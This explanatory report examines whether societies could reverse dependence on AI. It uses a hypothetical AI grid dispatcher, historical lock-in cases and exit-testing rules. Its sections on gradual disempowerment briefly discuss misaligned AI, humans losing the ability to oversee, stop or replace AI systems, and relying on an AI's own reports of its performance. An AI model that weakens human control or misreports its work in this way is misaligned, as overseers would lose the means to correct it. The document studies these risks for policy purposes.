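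The estimated size of the trap depends on how the question is asked. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy paper by the same team, reports that 33% of TikTok users said outright that they would prefer a world without it, far below the 60% in the table. For Instagram the figure was 57%, above the 46% in the table. A student might also welcome a four-week break but oppose a permanent closure. But the shutdown would have covered only participating students, so it may have understated how much people would value a complete one. Bursztyn and colleagues also acknowledge that students are not typical of all users.

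A company can profit from such a trap by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from other phones in green bubbles that some teenagers find embarrassing. In *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, Donaldson (2026) describes later research with the similar conclusion that platforms can keep their users without addicting them if leaving is worse than staying.

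The same questions could help measure dependence on AI. A regulator could ask firms how much they would need to be paid to stop using AI for a month, and then how much if all their competitors stopped too. A much lower second figure would suggest that competition, more than the usefulness of AI, was keeping them from leaving.

### Firms and states with rivals

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how competition can push firms to use more AI than is good for them as a group. When firms in a market replace workers with AI, the laid-off workers have less to spend on those firms' products. In the paper's illustrative figures, a task that costs 100 in wages costs 30 with AI, so a firm saves 70 by automating it. The worker's lost spending costs the industry 35, but in a market of ten equal firms, the firm that automated loses only 3.5 of that. Before the cost of fitting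 AI into the work, that firm gains 66.5, while the ten firms together gain only 35.

If only one firm brought its workers back, it would give up the full saving and recover only a tenth of the lost sales. This resembles the version of the regional example in which staying gives an advantage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement among the firms would hold. They propose a tax on automation equal to the harm each firm causes the others, which would be 31.5 per task in this example.

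The model covers lost sales but not whether firms could find or retrain the workers they once had. Its basic version also assumes the firms' owners spend none of their gains in the same market. But the incentive would be similar for any harm that a firm mostly passes on to others, such as the risk that a whole industry fails at once because no firm kept a fallback. The trap is weaker where AI brings little advantage, because a firm could give it up alone without losing much business.

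*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) extends Arthur's idea of lock-in to people who delegate work to AI. Each person may sensibly delegate to save effort, but if everyone does so without common rules for checking the results, shared standards of knowledge decline. Hila argues that institutions can prevent this by setting norms that bind everyone. The argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

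States have a harder problem than firms because no government above them can impose a tax. If two rival states both planned military operations with AI, and one went back to human planners, it would probably plan more slowly than the other. Both might prefer to go back together, but each would want proof that the other had done so. Satellites can help inspectors count missile silos, but they can't show whether a planning staff has consulted an AI model. In other areas, such as checking tax returns, a state could stop using AI on its own without giving a rival much of an advantage.

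### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known historical case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur describes how Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to keep the typing bars of his machine from jamming. The layout outlived that problem because, as the economic historian Paul David explained in 1985, employers bought QWERTY machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned QWERTY because employers had those machines. Changing a keyboard was easier than changing typists' habits, so manufacturers built machines to suit the typists.

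David's account became famous partly because a better keyboard seemed to exist. August Dvorak patented an alternative in the 1930s, and Arthur cites a report that it was 35% faster. David cites US Navy tests from the Second World War, which suggested that the gains would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in 1990. They found that the Navy had not compared similar groups of typists in the same way, and that Dvorak, who stood to profit from his patent, may have been involved in the tests. They preferred a 1956 US government study, in which typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. Typists who then received extra training on QWERTY improved faster than those who continued with Dvorak's layout. Dvorak's supporters have accused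 the director of that study of bias too, but later research has generally found that his layout has an advantage of only a few per cent.

This criticism undermines the claim that the standard trapped typists with a much worse keyboard, but not David's explanation of how the standard spread and lasted. Today anyone can change a computer's keyboard layout in its settings without waiting for other people to switch. Few people bother, probably because they expect to gain too little to justify weeks of slow typing. A standard can therefore last 150 years without most of its users wanting to leave.

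Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water for cooling, gained an early lead over other nuclear reactors when the US Navy developed a compact version for submarines. Government support and cheap early contracts then helped manufacturers build more of them and learn from the experience. In a 1990 study, Robin Cowan argued that rival designs might have proved better with equal development, but this is hard to test because nobody developed them equally. The lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada continued to build heavy-water reactors and Britain built many gas-cooled ones.

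### Cash in Sweden

In Sweden, people have kept the right to pay with cash but found it increasingly hard to use. In 2010, 40% of people had paid cash for their most recent purchase in a shop. That share fell to 10% in 2023 and 5% in 2025, according to the *Payments Report 2026* (2026) of the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. Notes and coins remained legal tender throughout, but Swedish law generally let shops refuse cash by putting up a sign.

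Customers, shops and banks each had less reason to deal with cash as the others gave it up. People who could pay by card almost everywhere carried fewer notes, which left shops with fewer cash sales to cover the cost of change, security and transport. If those costs were entirely fixed, the fall in use from 10% to 5% would have doubled the cost per cash sale. Hürriyet Daily News' *Cash-free Sweden backpedals on banknotes* reported that most bank branches had stopped handling cash. Both shops and customers therefore had to look elsewhere for cash services. By 2025, about one in three people who had wanted to pay cash in a shop had been refused.

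Shops have given up cash more slowly than their customers have. Nearly a decade ago, two-thirds of Swedish retailers said they would stop accepting it by 2030, according to Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026). But the trade association Svensk Handel found in *Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel* (2026) that 85% of 300 retailers still accepted it in April 2026.

Seven in ten Swedish households told the Riksbank that they could manage without cash, so most Swedes are not in the sort of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe. But almost half of respondents disliked the decline of cash, up from 36% in 2022. Those who said they needed it mentioned technical failures, crises and war. For them, cash is mainly a fallback, and they can't maintain it alone, because banknotes kept at home won't buy food if shops don't accept them.

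#### A legal target that the banks still met

In 2025 Bankomat, which runs most of Sweden's cash machines, began transporting its own cash instead of using a contractor. The change went badly, and at times between May and September up to 30% of its machines were out of service. In some counties, only one or a few still worked.

The banks nevertheless met their legal target for withdrawals, under which no more than 0.3% of the population may live over 25 kilometres from a withdrawal point. They could count ICA supermarkets, which made up about 41% of withdrawal points by December. But these shops pay out cash only to customers of two banks, and only if there is enough in the till. The Riksbank also cites a calculation that banks could remove 838 cash machines from Sweden's three largest cities and still comply.

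People could pass this reversibility check while the fallback was failing, because it measured the distance to a withdrawal point but not whether a particular person could get money there or how many people the point could serve in an emergency.

#### The measures of 2025 and 2026

A government inquiry into the position of cash presented its final report in December 2024 (Riksbank, *Payments Report 2025*, 2025). In 2025 the Riksbank backed the inquiry's proposal to require sellers of essential goods to accept cash (*Introduce obligation to accept cash and strengthen banks' responsibility for cash*). Parliament then voted for a narrower duty (Riksdag, *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*). Since 1 July 2026, food shops and pharmacies with staffed checkouts have had to accept cash, with some exceptions.

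The exceptions are broad. The *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026) exempts a shop if handling cash would make it unsafe or cost so much that it would have to close. A shop may also refuse a particular cash sale for an acceptable reason, and none has to take more than 25 coins at once. Dagens PS reported that the law has no penalties and that the government had not proposed any system for supervising shops. Coop, a supermarket chain with 800 stores, said that one would remain cash-free after repeated robberies. The Swiss broadcaster SRF concluded in *Läden in Schweden müssen wieder Bargeld annehmen* that cash was not making a real comeback.

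The rules for banks are stricter. A companion law in Svensk författningssamling (2026), the official statute book, requires banks with more than 70 billion kronor in public deposits to provide businesses with suitable services for obtaining change and depositing their takings. Shops can't keep accepting cash if they have nowhere to deposit it. A government agency supervises the banks.

The Riksbank opened two new cash management offices and advised households to keep about 1,000 kronor in cash per adult. It also agreed with banks and other companies that shops selling essential goods should be able to take more card payments when data connections fail. The arrangement began on the same day as the cash law (*Offline card payments* (2026)). Cash alone would be a weak fallback, since shops that take about one payment in 20 in cash would need to handle roughly 20 times as many cash payments if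 cards stopped working.

These measures aim to keep enough shops and banks handling cash that people can use it when they need to. They don't require people to give up cards or even to use cash regularly. This is much easier than persuading a whole country to go back to cash, but somebody must keep paying for a service that few people use. Food retailers object that they now bear too much of that cost.

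### The day Sweden changed sides

Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although their neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. A Swede who switched to the right before everyone else would have caused a crash. Arthur opens his paper with a similar choice, on an imaginary island where drivers may use either side of the road. Once most drivers there favour one side, small inducements can't persuade individuals to use the other.

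In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament decided in 1963 to switch to the right anyway and set up a commission to organise the change. Over the next four years, workers prepared new junctions and road markings, and bus companies bought or rebuilt thousands of buses so that passengers could get off on the other side. The commission also ran a publicity campaign, with its logo on milk cartons and a pop song about keeping to the right.

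Sweden switched to driving on the right at 5 am on Sunday 3 September 1967. The authorities banned most private traffic for several hours before and after the change, and for longer in some cities, while crews uncovered or replaced about 360,000 road signs. Shortly before five, any vehicles still on the road had to stop, move carefully to the other side and wait. Police, soldiers and volunteers directed traffic, and speed limits were lower at first. The project cost about 628 million kronor, about 5% more than planned. There were fewer road accidents than usual on the Monday after the change, perhaps because people drove more carefully, but accident rates returned to their earlier level within about two years.

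Once traffic had moved to the right, drivers had strong reasons to comply, because anyone who stayed on the left would have endangered themselves and everyone could see who was on the wrong side. Enforcement served mostly to prevent confusion during the first days.

### Could people leave AI together?

Sweden had one authority that could bind every driver, a single date and an alternative that was ready by then. The authority does not have to be a government. In 1886, railway companies in the southern United States agreed to change their track gauge, and over two days workers moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track. The companies had prepared the track and many of their trains in advance. They also wanted to exchange traffic with northern railways, so none stood to gain by keeping the old gauge.

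Leaving AI would be harder on each count. A national regulator could set a date for firms in its country to stop using it but couldn't bind their foreign competitors, and no comparable authority exists over rival states. A firm that secretly kept using AI might gain from it, unlike a driver who stayed on the left, and inspectors would have more trouble catching the firm. The alternative to AI may not be ready either. Swedish drivers needed new habits but already knew how to drive, whereas the region in year ten would have to train its dispatchers from scratch.

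Some groups are better placed than others to leave together. Operators of neighbouring electricity grids already have to follow common technical rules and can see one another's power flows. They could agree on a date to leave the AI system, if each had a working crew by then. A hospital association or a professional body might do the same for work in which its members don't compete much.

The region's neighbours could also take a smaller step, based on the Swedish cash law. A shared rule could require every grid to accept hand-made schedules from any other grid that needed to send them, even if all of them normally used AI. No grid would have to give up its AI system, and if one region alone stopped using AI, it would keep at least some of its trade. But someone would have to enforce the rule, because each neighbour would save money by letting its ability to handle such schedules lapse.

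## Loss of the authority or the wish to go back

Even if every neighbouring grid agreed to accept hand-made schedules, somebody in the region would still have to order the return to manual dispatch. That takes authority and a reason to use it, and years of dependence can weaken both. The law may still allow a minister to switch off the AI dispatcher long after she has lost the political strength to do so, and by then few voters may want her to.

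### Keeping rights but losing leverage

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people's work and cooperation, which creates an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering but is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

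They then ask what would happen if AI did most of the work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their labour. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, consumers would have much less influence over what the economy produces.

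Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States have built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and automated its police would need less from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without bargaining with taxpayers.

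Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could survive despite the damage it did to people.

Losses in one area can also make the others worse. Suppose a government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs. They have an income again, but they rely on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, AI companies can use their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion, much as the tobacco industry did for decades.

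Formal rights could survive all of this. Citizens would still vote and politicians would still pass laws, even if AI systems recommended, drafted and carried out those laws. In the grid's first year, the dispatchers could have gone on strike or refused an order to cut off a town that had voted against the government. By year ten, the government doesn't need the dispatchers' consent, so residents have lost a protection that most of them probably never knew they had.

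Rentier states are the closest thing to a historical test of the argument, but researchers disagree about what they show. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that oil-exporting countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that rising oil income generally did not make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that democratic institutions can survive for decades after a government finds another source of income. But Norway still needs its citizens' work, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that no longer needed that work.

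How much influence citizens have to lose is also debatable. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 US policy questions and found that average citizens had little independent effect on the outcomes after accounting for the preferences of economic elites and interest groups. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of such questions, so most people often get what they want anyway. If they get it only because richer people want the same things, they have little protection once their interests diverge.

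### Would everyone lose control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the machines' human owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. The few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would also have strong reasons to protect their own positions. If their AI systems were aligned, meaning that the systems did what people intended, the systems could warn these leaders before it was too late. Davidson therefore expects that gradual disempowerment would either require misaligned AI or end with a small group holding most of the power. He guesses that either of these is about ten times more likely than all humans losing power despite aligned AI.

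Kulveit has replied that an AI system can do what its developer wants and still contribute to the problem. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution rather than the people who nominally run it. Ownership is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because property rights depend on a state to enforce them. Someone who loses their savings today can start again by working, but they could not do so if nobody needed human labour.

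Kulveit illustrates the gap between formal and real power with Britain's tax authority, which collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Critics objected that English kings lost their power by force. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion that leading politicians had invited. These events look more like a takeover than a gradual drift. But much of the later decline in royal power was peaceful. The monarch still has the legal power to refuse assent to a law, but none has done so since 1708.

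Reversibility depends less on whether an AI system or a small group of people ends up in control, because residents who wanted manual dispatch back could not order it in either case. The difference would matter if the group could be persuaded or replaced.

Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it has begun. This is a fair reason not to settle every detail now. But slow changes can go unnoticed, as the loss of the region's dispatchers did, and people may need the influence they are losing in order to respond. Kulveit and colleagues propose making the process more visible by tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation.

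Later work connects the loss of authority to the loss of skill. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) describes a tipping point after which relying on human decisions no longer makes sense, and people may then lose the ability to make them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process in which people delegate because they are slower than AI, lose their abilities as a result, and find it harder to resist delegating more. A minister without experts of her own would struggle to judge whether to switch the system off, let alone defend her decision.

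### Policies that create their own defenders

A government can also lose its freedom to reverse a decision because it has created supporters for that decision. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Paul Pierson (2000) applied Arthur's ideas about competing technologies to politics. People plan around a policy by learning particular skills, making investments or joining organisations, and would lose much of the benefit if the policy ended. Political scientists call such effects policy feedback.

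Pierson argued that politics is especially prone to lock-in. Groups that gain power can use it to change the rules in their favour. It is often hard to tell whether a policy has worked, and a bad policy has no direct competitor to displace it. Politicians also tend to plan only as far as the next election, and many constitutions deliberately make change difficult.

Social Security, the US public pension programme, is a standard example. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) showed that as the programme grew, older Americans went from relatively inactive in politics to the most active age group. It gave them income, free time and something to defend. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed moving part of Social Security into private accounts, but Congress never voted on the plan.

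But a policy can create opponents. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare's cover for serious illness and charged older people extra to pay for it. Many of those charged the most already had similar cover. They protested, and Congress repealed most of the law the following year. A policy is easiest to reverse when the people paying for it notice the cost before others come to rely on the benefits.

The AI dispatcher would probably create more defenders than opponents. Suppose that going back would cost 500 battery owners 20,000 a year each, and that the lower risk of a catastrophic blackout would be worth 15 a year to each of a million households. The region would gain 15 million a year and lose 10 million. But each battery owner would have over 1,300 times as much at stake as each household, and would be much more likely to hire a lobbyist.

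Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects workers, suppliers and other firms whose income depends on AI to form an "AI-loyalist" bloc, opposed by a movement of people who have lost jobs or autonomy. He criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving out this conflict. These accounts include feedback that makes matters worse, but little of the resistance that could slow or redirect the process. He also doubts that disempowerment would unfold in the same way everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

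History supports Jedlička's prediction that people will resist, but not necessarily that they will succeed. He acknowledges that the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811–1812, often had only a short-lived effect. Hollywood writers did better in 2023, when a strike of almost five months won them limits on studios' use of AI. They could win because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of leverage. People who want to keep the option of going back may therefore have to organise while their work is still needed.

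### How use changes what people want

A minister with the power to restore manual dispatch might still decide not to, because she and her voters had come to prefer the AI system. Familiarity can strongly affect what people prefer even when nobody has lost a skill. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, asked Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others, to choose between combinations of reliability and price.

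| Customers' current service | Preferred what they had | Preferred the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable | 60.2% | 5.7%, with bills 30% lower |
| Less reliable | 58.3% | 5.8%, with bills 30% higher |

Most people in both groups preferred the service they already had, although the survey offered six options. People with frequent power cuts may have adapted by buying torches or generators, or the two groups may have differed from the start. If adaptation explains the result, the region's residents would get used to the AI dispatcher's service. Going back to year-one reliability would then feel like a loss, even to people who were satisfied with it at the time.

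#### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users' attachment to an AI model has already changed a company's plans. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. After protests from paying customers, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, but it restored the model only for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style and reports that some users had become attached to it.

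OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, about six months after the first attempt. It explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to other models. By January, 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. Developers could still use it through the API, which gives other programs access to OpenAI's models. A few days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some users were making their own replacements, in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

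The 0.1% figure understates the attached group's share of the users who could select GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select the model. The group was still a small minority, yet it delayed the withdrawal by half a year.

The case doesn't show that using GPT-4o changed what people wanted, since many may have liked its manner from the start. The protesters also wanted a particular AI model back, which is little evidence of whether they could manage without AI. Still, a government that tried to withdraw a system most people used every day could expect a much larger protest from people who can vote.

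#### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers have long asked how much weight to give a preference people formed because they had no alternative. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, meaning that people unknowingly stop wanting what they cannot have.

Sen similarly argued that deprived people with little hope of improvement may learn to be content with very little, so their contentment is poor evidence that they are doing well. He cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen saw no sign that the widows were healthier.

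Knowing they can't have manual dispatch might similarly lead the region's residents to say they don't miss it. But it would be wrong to dismiss their opinion for that reason alone, since the AI system may be better. Officials could also use the idea of adaptive preferences as an excuse to overrule anyone who disagreed with them.

Elster suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the countryside, and prefers the city because of that experience, should still prefer it after moving back to the countryside. An adaptive preference would change again with the surroundings. Residents who had lived with both kinds of dispatch and still favoured the AI system would have a better-informed preference than residents who had known only one kind.

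#### Preference inversion

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, propose a more specific concept for AI. They use the term preference inversion for dependence that people experience as a preference. It requires three conditions to hold together:

- The person prefers to keep delegating the task to AI.
- The person can no longer do it unaided to the required standard.
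- The person discounts or denies the loss.

Margondai and colleagues regard an accountant who prefers software but can still do the sums by hand as delegating in an ordinary, rational way, which does not meet their definition of inversion. They take the same view of an accountant who can no longer do the sums but knows exactly what she has given up. They argue that where inversion is widespread, restoring people's independence becomes a political and cultural problem as well as a design problem, because people may not want it restored.

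Nobody has tested preference inversion directly. Margondai and colleagues propose a long-term study of a related claim, that people's unaided performance holds up until they have delegated a certain amount and then falls sharply. A steady decline would count against their threshold, but even a sharp fall would not show that people had come to deny their loss. To test for that, researchers would also need to ask people how well they expected to do without AI, measure how well they did, and see whether the result changed what they wanted.

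The definition also leaves out some important cases. Most residents never knew how to dispatch a grid, and younger dispatchers who trained with the AI never had the old skill, so neither group can lose it. A region could also meet only the first two conditions, because it fully understands its dependence, and still be unable to leave.

### Is dependence the normal price of progress?

Many societies have given up the ability to return to older methods and been glad they did. About 40% of US workers farmed in 1900, compared with under 2% today, and the country could not feed itself if it went back to horses and hand tools. Synthetic fertiliser helps feed roughly half the world's population. Large cities could not function for long without electricity. A government that had insisted on keeping the old methods ready would have kept millions of people and animals in reserve for a return that almost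 nobody wanted.

The same reasoning could apply to AI. In the earlier example, a fully reliable fallback was worth 10, twice its upkeep of 5. If the chance of needing it were 0.01 instead of 0.2, it would be worth only 0.5, and the region would do better to abandon it. Preferring the new system would then be a sensible response to experience.

Losing influence may not be a tragedy. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, pointed out that the aristocracy lost relative power through the industrial revolution and that people generally don't consider this bad. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and their descendants could share in the gains as workers and voters. The comparison may not hold if the power goes to AI systems or to a very small group.

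One reply to the broader objection is that earlier technologies did not choose goals. A tractor does not decide what to plant, but an AI dispatcher may have to weigh cheap power against clean power, or choose which district loses supply in an emergency, and people might not notice if its priorities differed from theirs. This reply is strongest for systems that set priorities or advise on whether to keep them, and weaker for systems with a narrow, fixed task, such as the AI that adjusts cooling in Google's data centres. Companies and bureaucracies also pursue their own goals, and people depended on them long before AI.

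Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to an AI system could be a grave mistake if the system is well aligned and more competent than people. His argument depends on people being right that the system is aligned. If they are wrong, they may need to take decisions back but have given up the means to do so because they trusted the system. Whether to hand decisions to AI became a public dispute in November 2026, which Axios and Newsweek covered.

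Another reply is that people understand how older technologies fail. Engineers have a century of experience with broken tractors and overloaded transformers, whereas an AI system might work well for years and then fail in a situation nobody had tested. But societies came to depend on the older technologies before they had that experience. Cities and farms relied on fossil fuels long before most people understood the danger to the climate. Depending on a technology before understanding it is therefore not new, but it can do great harm. Few people want to give up electricity or tractors, but many regret how hard it has been to change what powers them.

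Independent operators also limited the damage from mistakes. The world has over 500 million farms, and if one farmer chooses the wrong seed, the neighbours still have a harvest. Thousands of organisations may use the same AI model, so one flaw could affect them all at once. This argument works well for farming but badly for electricity, since a single operator often runs a whole regional grid and faults can spread across borders. In 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Regions could reduce the risk from AI by using systems from different developers, as long as those systems did not share weaknesses.

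Margondai and colleagues also argue that AI can replace judgement, whereas writing replaced only memory and calculators only arithmetic. They accept that fears about earlier tools, such as Socrates' warning in Plato that writing would make people forgetful, proved exaggerated. They add that companies may design AI products to keep people using them, and that some products adapt to each user over time. These points apply well to a chatbot that remembers its users. They apply less to a grid dispatcher, which doesn't need to hold anyone's attention, although its supplier still wants to keep the contract.

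The comparison with electricity also leaves out the control that people kept. Cities can't go back to gaslight and horses, but they have engineers who understand the grid and can repair it, restart it after a blackout and replace its parts. Hospitals keep generators for outages. If the region gave up manual dispatch but kept people who could detect the AI system's mistakes, restrict what it does and replace it, the loss would be similar to what earlier societies accepted with electricity. If the region also relied on the system's own reports to judge whether it was working well, it would be giving up much more.

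## Testing whether a reversal would work

The region could turn the AI dispatcher off for a day, let a human crew take over and see how much of the region still had power, rather than trust the dispatcher's own reports. Few rules require such a test. Many require only that an exit exist, which an inspector can confirm by reading a contract or pressing a button. Stricter rules require someone to use all or part of the exit and record what happened.

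| Rule | What someone has to show | How often | Who runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stop function | The system halts in a safe state | Before sale | The supplier |
| EU financial rules, exit plans | The bank could leave a technology supplier without disruption | Periodically, with no fixed interval | The bank |
| US airline rules, manual flying | Pilots can fly certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator | Every two to three years, on top of regular checks | The airline |
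| North American grid rules, restart | Selected power plants can start without outside power | At least every three years | The plant's operator |

### The stop function in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act regulates more strictly than any others it allows. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that overseers can override an output, decide not to use the system, or halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Another article requires suppliers to test that their systems meet such requirements before selling them. Article 14 itself doesn't require anyone to practise doing the work after stopping the system.

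It also doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Even then, the rule might not cover the region's dispatcher. The Act's list includes AI that serves as a safety component in the electricity supply. Under the 2026 regulation, whether a system counts as one depends on the purpose its supplier gives it, and AI meant only for purposes such as efficiency or automation doesn't count. A supplier that sold its dispatcher as a way to cut costs could argue that it isn't a safety component.

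If the article did apply, the words "safe state" could matter a great deal. Halting the dispatcher in year ten would cause a blackout, so it could halt safely only if something else was ready to take over. A regulator might therefore insist on a working fallback, although the article doesn't explicitly require one.

### Exit plans at European banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks and other financial firms since January 2025. The text reproduced by Springlex (2022) requires a firm to be able to leave a technology supplier without disrupting its business, breaching regulations or harming its service to clients. The firm must also write exit plans, test them "sufficiently" and review them periodically. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) summarises a supplementary regulation that requires a plan for each contract, based on realistic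 scenarios. These provisions don't define what a plan must achieve to pass a test, so a bank might count a managers' discussion of the plan as one.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, says in *IT and cybersecurity risks* (2024) that 21% of banks reported weaknesses in their contingency and exit plans in 2023. ECB inspectors consistently found problems with how banks developed and tested exit strategies, and in some cases banks had carried out no recovery tests.

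Those findings predate DORA, but the difficulty has persisted. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced to external companies were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, and 95% of those were also difficult or impossible to take back in-house. For about 78% of all these functions, then, banks could not easily do either. The first data the ECB collected under DORA, in 2025, confirmed the pattern.

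These figures are hard to reconcile with a legal duty to be able to leave without disruption, although "difficult" covers a wide range and a bank may still manage a difficult exit. The EU Data Act should make changing cloud suppliers cheaper, but it won't give banks the staff to do the work themselves.

More recent evidence is less specific. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the latest supervisory review found deficiencies at 92% of banks, but this figure covers cyber and technology risks in general. *Banques : la BCE va examiner leur dépendance au cloud* (Libnanews, 2026) reported that the ECB plans a targeted review of banks' dependence on cloud services.

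In its 2025 guide to cloud outsourcing, the ECB asks for more detail than DORA requires. According to CMS's *ECB issues new guidance on outsourcing cloud services*, an exit plan should include milestones, the tasks and skills required, and rough estimates of time and cost. Those details would provide most of what is needed to test whether an exit would work, although the ECB (2025) notes that the guide is not legally binding.

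In a 2024 stress test, the ECB asked 109 banks how they would recover from a cyberattack that had badly damaged their main databases. All 109 filled in a questionnaire, and 28 also had to carry out a recovery and provide evidence that it had worked. The ECB concluded that banks were generally well prepared but could improve in some areas. The exercise tested whether banks could restore their systems, which is easier than operating without them.

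### Manual flying practice

Airline rules require more direct tests of people. Since 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required airline pilots to practise several manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including slow flight, recovery from a stall, and flying without reliable airspeed readings. Instructors can see whether a pilot manages each one. Since 2013, the FAA has also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, but it does not require this.

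The evidence that such rules preserve skill is indirect. Haslbeck and Hoermann's study suggests recent practice helps. But European airline pilots already take simulator checks about twice a year, and the long-haul pilots in that study still flew less accurately than the short-haul ones. A few sessions a year may keep pilots above a minimum standard without fully replacing everyday practice. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA did not know how often airline pilots flew by hand, which made it hard to judge whether they were getting enough practice.

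### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most power plants need electricity to start, so restoring a grid after a total blackout depends on the few that can start without outside power, which is called a black start. NERC's standards require operators of these plants to test them at least every three years, and European rules set the same interval. Grid operators must train their control-room staff in restoration every year. They must also verify the whole restoration plan at least every five years by analysing real events, running simulations or testing.

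Operators don't black out a whole grid to test whether it restarts, so the best evidence comes from accidental blackouts. After Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, operators restored the transmission network in about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, with help from connections to France and Morocco. This shows that a restart can work, but not how much the tests contributed.

A plant meant to restart a power grid can pass its test in mild weather and fail in the conditions that make a restart necessary. The Texas grid came within minutes of collapse during a freeze in February 2021. The Wall Street Journal later reported that nine of the 13 plants first in line to restart it had suffered outages at some point in the crisis.

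A black-start test also doesn't show that people can run the grid without their usual software. NERC's yearly test of backup control centres comes closer, since they must be able to take over and operate for at least two hours. But a backup centre can run a copy of the same software, with the same flaws.

### What a reversal test should specify

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Their plan for an intervention would identify what to stop, who can authorise it, how other components will respond and which functions must continue by independent means. A reversal test needs those details as well as a standard that the people taking over must meet. For the regional grid, it might look like this:

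| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who takes over? | A crew employed by the region, at least half of them hired since the AI dispatcher arrived |
| Without which systems? | The AI dispatcher, all other software from its supplier, and any rival AI |
| How soon, and for how long? | Within six hours, for 14 days |
| How well? | At least 80% of normal demand, with hospitals and water supply first |
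| At what cost? | No more than 3 million a day above normal |
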